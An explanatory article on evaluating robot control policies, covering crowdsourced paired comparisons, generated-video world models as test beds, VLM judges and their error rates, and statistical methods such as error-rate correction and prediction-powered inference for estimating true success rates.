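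To check the ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on each of the 612 tasks, for a total of 4,284 episodes. A ranking from about 100 paired comparisons came close to the ranking from all these episodes, and closer than the ranking from a conventional evaluation with 44 episodes per policy on 17 fixed tasks. This test slightly favours RoboArena because the reference ranking came from its own tasks.

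RoboArena makes human judging fairer and more varied, but every episode still needs a person. To keep evaluations coming, a laboratory earns one comparison of its own policy for each comparison it runs for others. For *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead hired up to 30 full-time operators, who collected 5,699 blind comparisons in 41 days at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. With two episodes per comparison and 2.4 minutes per episode, that is about 456 hours of work.

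Their software reduces the number of comparisons by choosing the pairs of policies whose order is least certain. It reached about 90% agreement with the full ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, while choosing pairs evenly took about 1,000. But a ranking may hold for only one kind of robot. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned five policies on separate sets of tasks for four types of robot, the four rankings agreed only weakly (0.24 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement).

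### Testing a policy in generated video

A video model can replace the robot in an evaluation. It receives an image and a series of robot movements, and generates the images that should follow. An evaluation starts from a photograph of a real scene. The policy chooses its first movements, the video model generates the result, and the policy chooses its next movements from the last generated image. This continues until the time limit, when an automated judge scores the video. Nobody has to reset the scene, and the policy can't damage a robot.

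*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) evaluated policies for a surgical robot that handles a needle and ties knots on a practice pad. The study tested three policies, each at two stages of training, on four tasks, ten times on the physical robot and ten times in generated video. It repeated every generated test three times because the video model's output varies.

The judge is a classifier trained on 2,310 short clips that people had labelled as a success, a physical anomaly (such as the gripper passing through the needle) or neither. It goes through the video in order and counts a success only if the robot completes the task before any anomaly appears.

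The researchers compared the classifier's ratings with human ratings using the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and falls if they rank the videos differently or if one set is higher overall. The classifier agreed with people (ICC 0.836) about as well as the two people who scored the videos agreed with each other (0.811).

The generated videos were less faithful to the real robot. Over the 24 combinations of policy, training stage and task, the classifier's success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.756. Some of the scatter is noise, because each real rate comes from only ten attempts. But the classifier's rates were also 15.3 percentage points too high on average.

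Most of this bias came from the video model. When people scored the same generated videos, the success rates were still 14.0 points too high, so a judge that matched their scores perfectly would have removed only about one point. In some videos, the needle snapped into a gripper that was not lined up with it. This would not have happened on a real robot, but people scored the videos as they appeared.

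The choice of training data made a much bigger difference. Video models, like reward models, need training data that includes failures. A version of the video model trained only on successful recordings overestimated success by 32.5 points, again with people as judges.

### Separating two kinds of error

Researchers can test the judge separately by showing it real videos. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 judged 100 real RoboArena clips, half of them successes. It labeled 66% of the successes and 10% of the failures as successes. At those rates, a policy that succeeds half the time would score $0.5\times0.66+0.5\times0.10=38\%$.

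This judge underestimated success, while the surgical video model overestimated it. If a laboratory used two such tools together, their errors could cancel out and produce an accurate success rate by luck. The next policy might fail in a different way, and the errors might no longer cancel. A laboratory therefore has to check the judge on real videos and the video model against real outcomes.

Faults in the generated video can also cause the judge to make errors. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that its VLM judge was worse at deciding whether the robot had succeeded when it used the generated wrist-camera view. That view contained more visual faults, which biased the judge. The judge now uses the wrist view only to look for faults in the generated video.

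In *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a fine-tuned VLM gave the same score as people to 87.8% of more than 5,000 generated videos. The scores covered video quality, instruction following and physical plausibility. This agreement is not enough to show that the videos are accurate, because a plausible video of a robot folding a towel can still differ from what the real robot would have done.

### Six policies and a correlation of 0.983

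In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported much closer agreement in October. They took six policies from RoboArena and 90 sessions in which all six had attempted the same task, for a total of 540 evaluations. Their video model, HF-WM, generated a video of each attempt from the first image and the policy's movements, and GPT-5 judged the result. The estimated success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and were off by 2.41 percentage points on average.

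A correlation over six policies is weak evidence because one unusual policy can produce most of it. If the true success rates are 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 90%, and an automated judge gives 18, 16, 14, 12, 10 and 90%, the correlation is 0.98 even though the judge ranks the first five policies in reverse order. Constant errors also don't affect correlation, so a judge that added 20 points to every policy's success rate would still have a correlation of 1.

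HF-WM avoided both of these problems. Its average error was small, and it ranked the policies correctly except for a tie between two whose real results differed by one success. But six policies form only 15 pairs, and a standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.85 to 0.998. The success rate can also be accurate even when individual verdicts are wrong. If the judge accepts ten failures and rejects ten successes among 90 attempts, the rate doesn't change.

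The test may also have been easier than evaluating a new policy. HF-WM appears to have received movements recorded in the real sessions, so the policy never had to react to a generated image. If the arm had failed to grasp an object and reached for it again, the recorded movements would include the second reach, a clue that the first grasp had failed. A laboratory evaluating a new policy without using a robot would not have these recordings. In the surgical study, the policies did react to the generated images, which may be one reason for the lower correlation there.

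### When the worse policy gets the higher score

A judge that accepts 90% of successes for each of two policies can still reverse their ranking if it also accepts a larger share of the worse policy's failures.

| Policy | True success rate | Failures accepted | Automated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 5% | $0.40\times0.90+0.60\times0.05=39\%$ |
| B | 30% | 25% | $0.30\times0.90+0.70\times0.25=44.5\%$ |

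Policy A is actually 10 points better than policy B, but the automated evaluator scores B 5.5 points higher. Running more episodes would only make the laboratory more confident that B is better.

*PROVE* (2026) compared a simulator's built-in success checks with its own stricter automated evaluator, using simulated robots that move around and handle objects. It ran four policies from 6,500 starting positions each, and the two methods disagreed on 8,677 episodes. People reviewed all of these episodes without knowing which method had given which verdict, and agreed with the stricter evaluator in 95.42% of them.

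| Policy | Built-in check | Stricter evaluator | Failures the built-in check accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awomo-0.5I | 86.8% (1st) | 46.3% (1st) | 80% |
| RLDX-1 | 70.0% (2nd) | 40.1% (4th) | 54% |
| PRTS | 66.1% (3rd) | 43.9% (2nd) | 56% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 53.1% (4th) | 41.1% (3rd) | 21% |

The last column is calculated from the published counts, assuming the stricter evaluator's verdicts are correct. The built-in checks counted about one in five of GR00T's failures as successes, and more than half of RLDX-1's, which moved RLDX-1 from last place to second. The true gaps between the lower three policies are only a few points, so their order is less certain than the finding that the checks are faulty. People did not review the episodes on which both evaluators agreed, and both could be wrong on some of them.

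### Correcting a success rate

If a laboratory knows a judge's error rates, it can work backwards from the automated success rate $q$ to the true rate $p$. Let TPR be the share of successes the judge accepts and FPR the share of failures it accepts. Then

$$q=p\,\text{TPR}+(1-p)\,\text{FPR}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad p=\frac{q-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

For policy A, this gives $(0.39-0.05)/(0.90-0.05)=40\%$. For policy B, it gives $(0.445-0.25)/(0.90-0.25)=30\%$, which restores the right order.

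The laboratory has to measure the error rates separately for each policy. If it used the average FPR of 15% for both, the formula would give 32% for A and 39% for B, which is still the wrong order. Using any other shared pair of error rates would also leave the order wrong, because the policy with the higher automated score would still get the higher corrected score, provided the judge accepts successes at a higher rate than failures.

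A VLM judge's accuracy on one policy may not carry over to another. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) asked VLMs to classify how each attempt had ended, using 200 attempts from each of three policies. Gemini 3.1 was right 63.1% of the time for one policy and 43.8% for another, though this task was harder than deciding between success and failure.

Measuring the error rates precisely takes many human labels. If a person checks 50 of policy B's failures and finds that the judge accepted a quarter of them, the 95% margin is about ±12 points. As the FPR rises from 13% to 37%, B's corrected success rate falls from 41% to 14%. The formula also magnifies noise when the judge is poor, because it divides by the difference between the two rates. With the rates measured in *OSCAR*, an error of one point in $q$ becomes 1.8 points in $p$.

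### Using a few human scores to correct many automated ones

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average directly, without estimating TPR and FPR. The laboratory collects a large number $N$ of automated scores $f_j$. A person also scores a small random sample of $n$ further episodes, which gives pairs of a human score $Y_i$ and an automated score $f_i$. The estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

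The second term measures how far off the automated scores are on average and corrects the first term by that amount. Suppose the judge gives policy B a success rate of 44.5% over 1,000 episodes. A person then scores 100 other episodes and counts 30 successes, while the judge counts 45 in the same 100. The correction is −15 points, and the estimate is 29.5%.

The sample that people review has to be random. *Physical AI* recommends that people review cases where an automated judge is uncertain. That is a good way to find mistakes, but it would miss the ones the judge makes with confidence, and simply averaging the corrections would give a biased estimate.

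How much human work this saves depends on how closely the human and automated scores agree. The uncertainty of a purely human estimate depends on the variance of $Y$, and that of the corrected estimate depends mainly on the variance of $Y-f$ once automated scores are plentiful. For policy A, these variances are 0.24 and 0.07, so 100 human scores combined with the automated ones are about as informative as 340 human scores alone. For policy B, they are 0.21 and 0.18, so 100 human scores are only about as informative as 114, although the corrected estimate is still right on average.

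In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a physical arm that picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere. They used a simulator in place of an automated judge. For each real trial, they recreated the scene in the simulator, with a 3D model of the object in the same position, and ran the policy there too. They then ran the policy in simulation on hundreds of other objects.

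Badithela and colleagues used 60 paired trials and up to 700 additional simulated objects, and needed over 25% fewer hardware trials to evaluate their first policy with the same precision. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. When they left out the hardest starting position for the second policy, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and the simulations no longer reduced the number of hardware trials needed.

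More simulation could not make up for a lack of real trials. The researchers increased the number of simulated runs to 50,000, but their best method had stopped improving by about 5,000. The remaining uncertainty came from the 60 real trials, which were the only way to measure the simulator's error.

Human scoring takes much less time when a robot can reset its own scene, because a person then only has to look at recordings. Zhou and colleagues found that someone can recheck 50 AutoEval episodes in one or two minutes. At that speed, checking all 850 episodes from a full day would take 17 to 34 minutes, so for these short tasks the reset policy saves far more labour than the success classifier.
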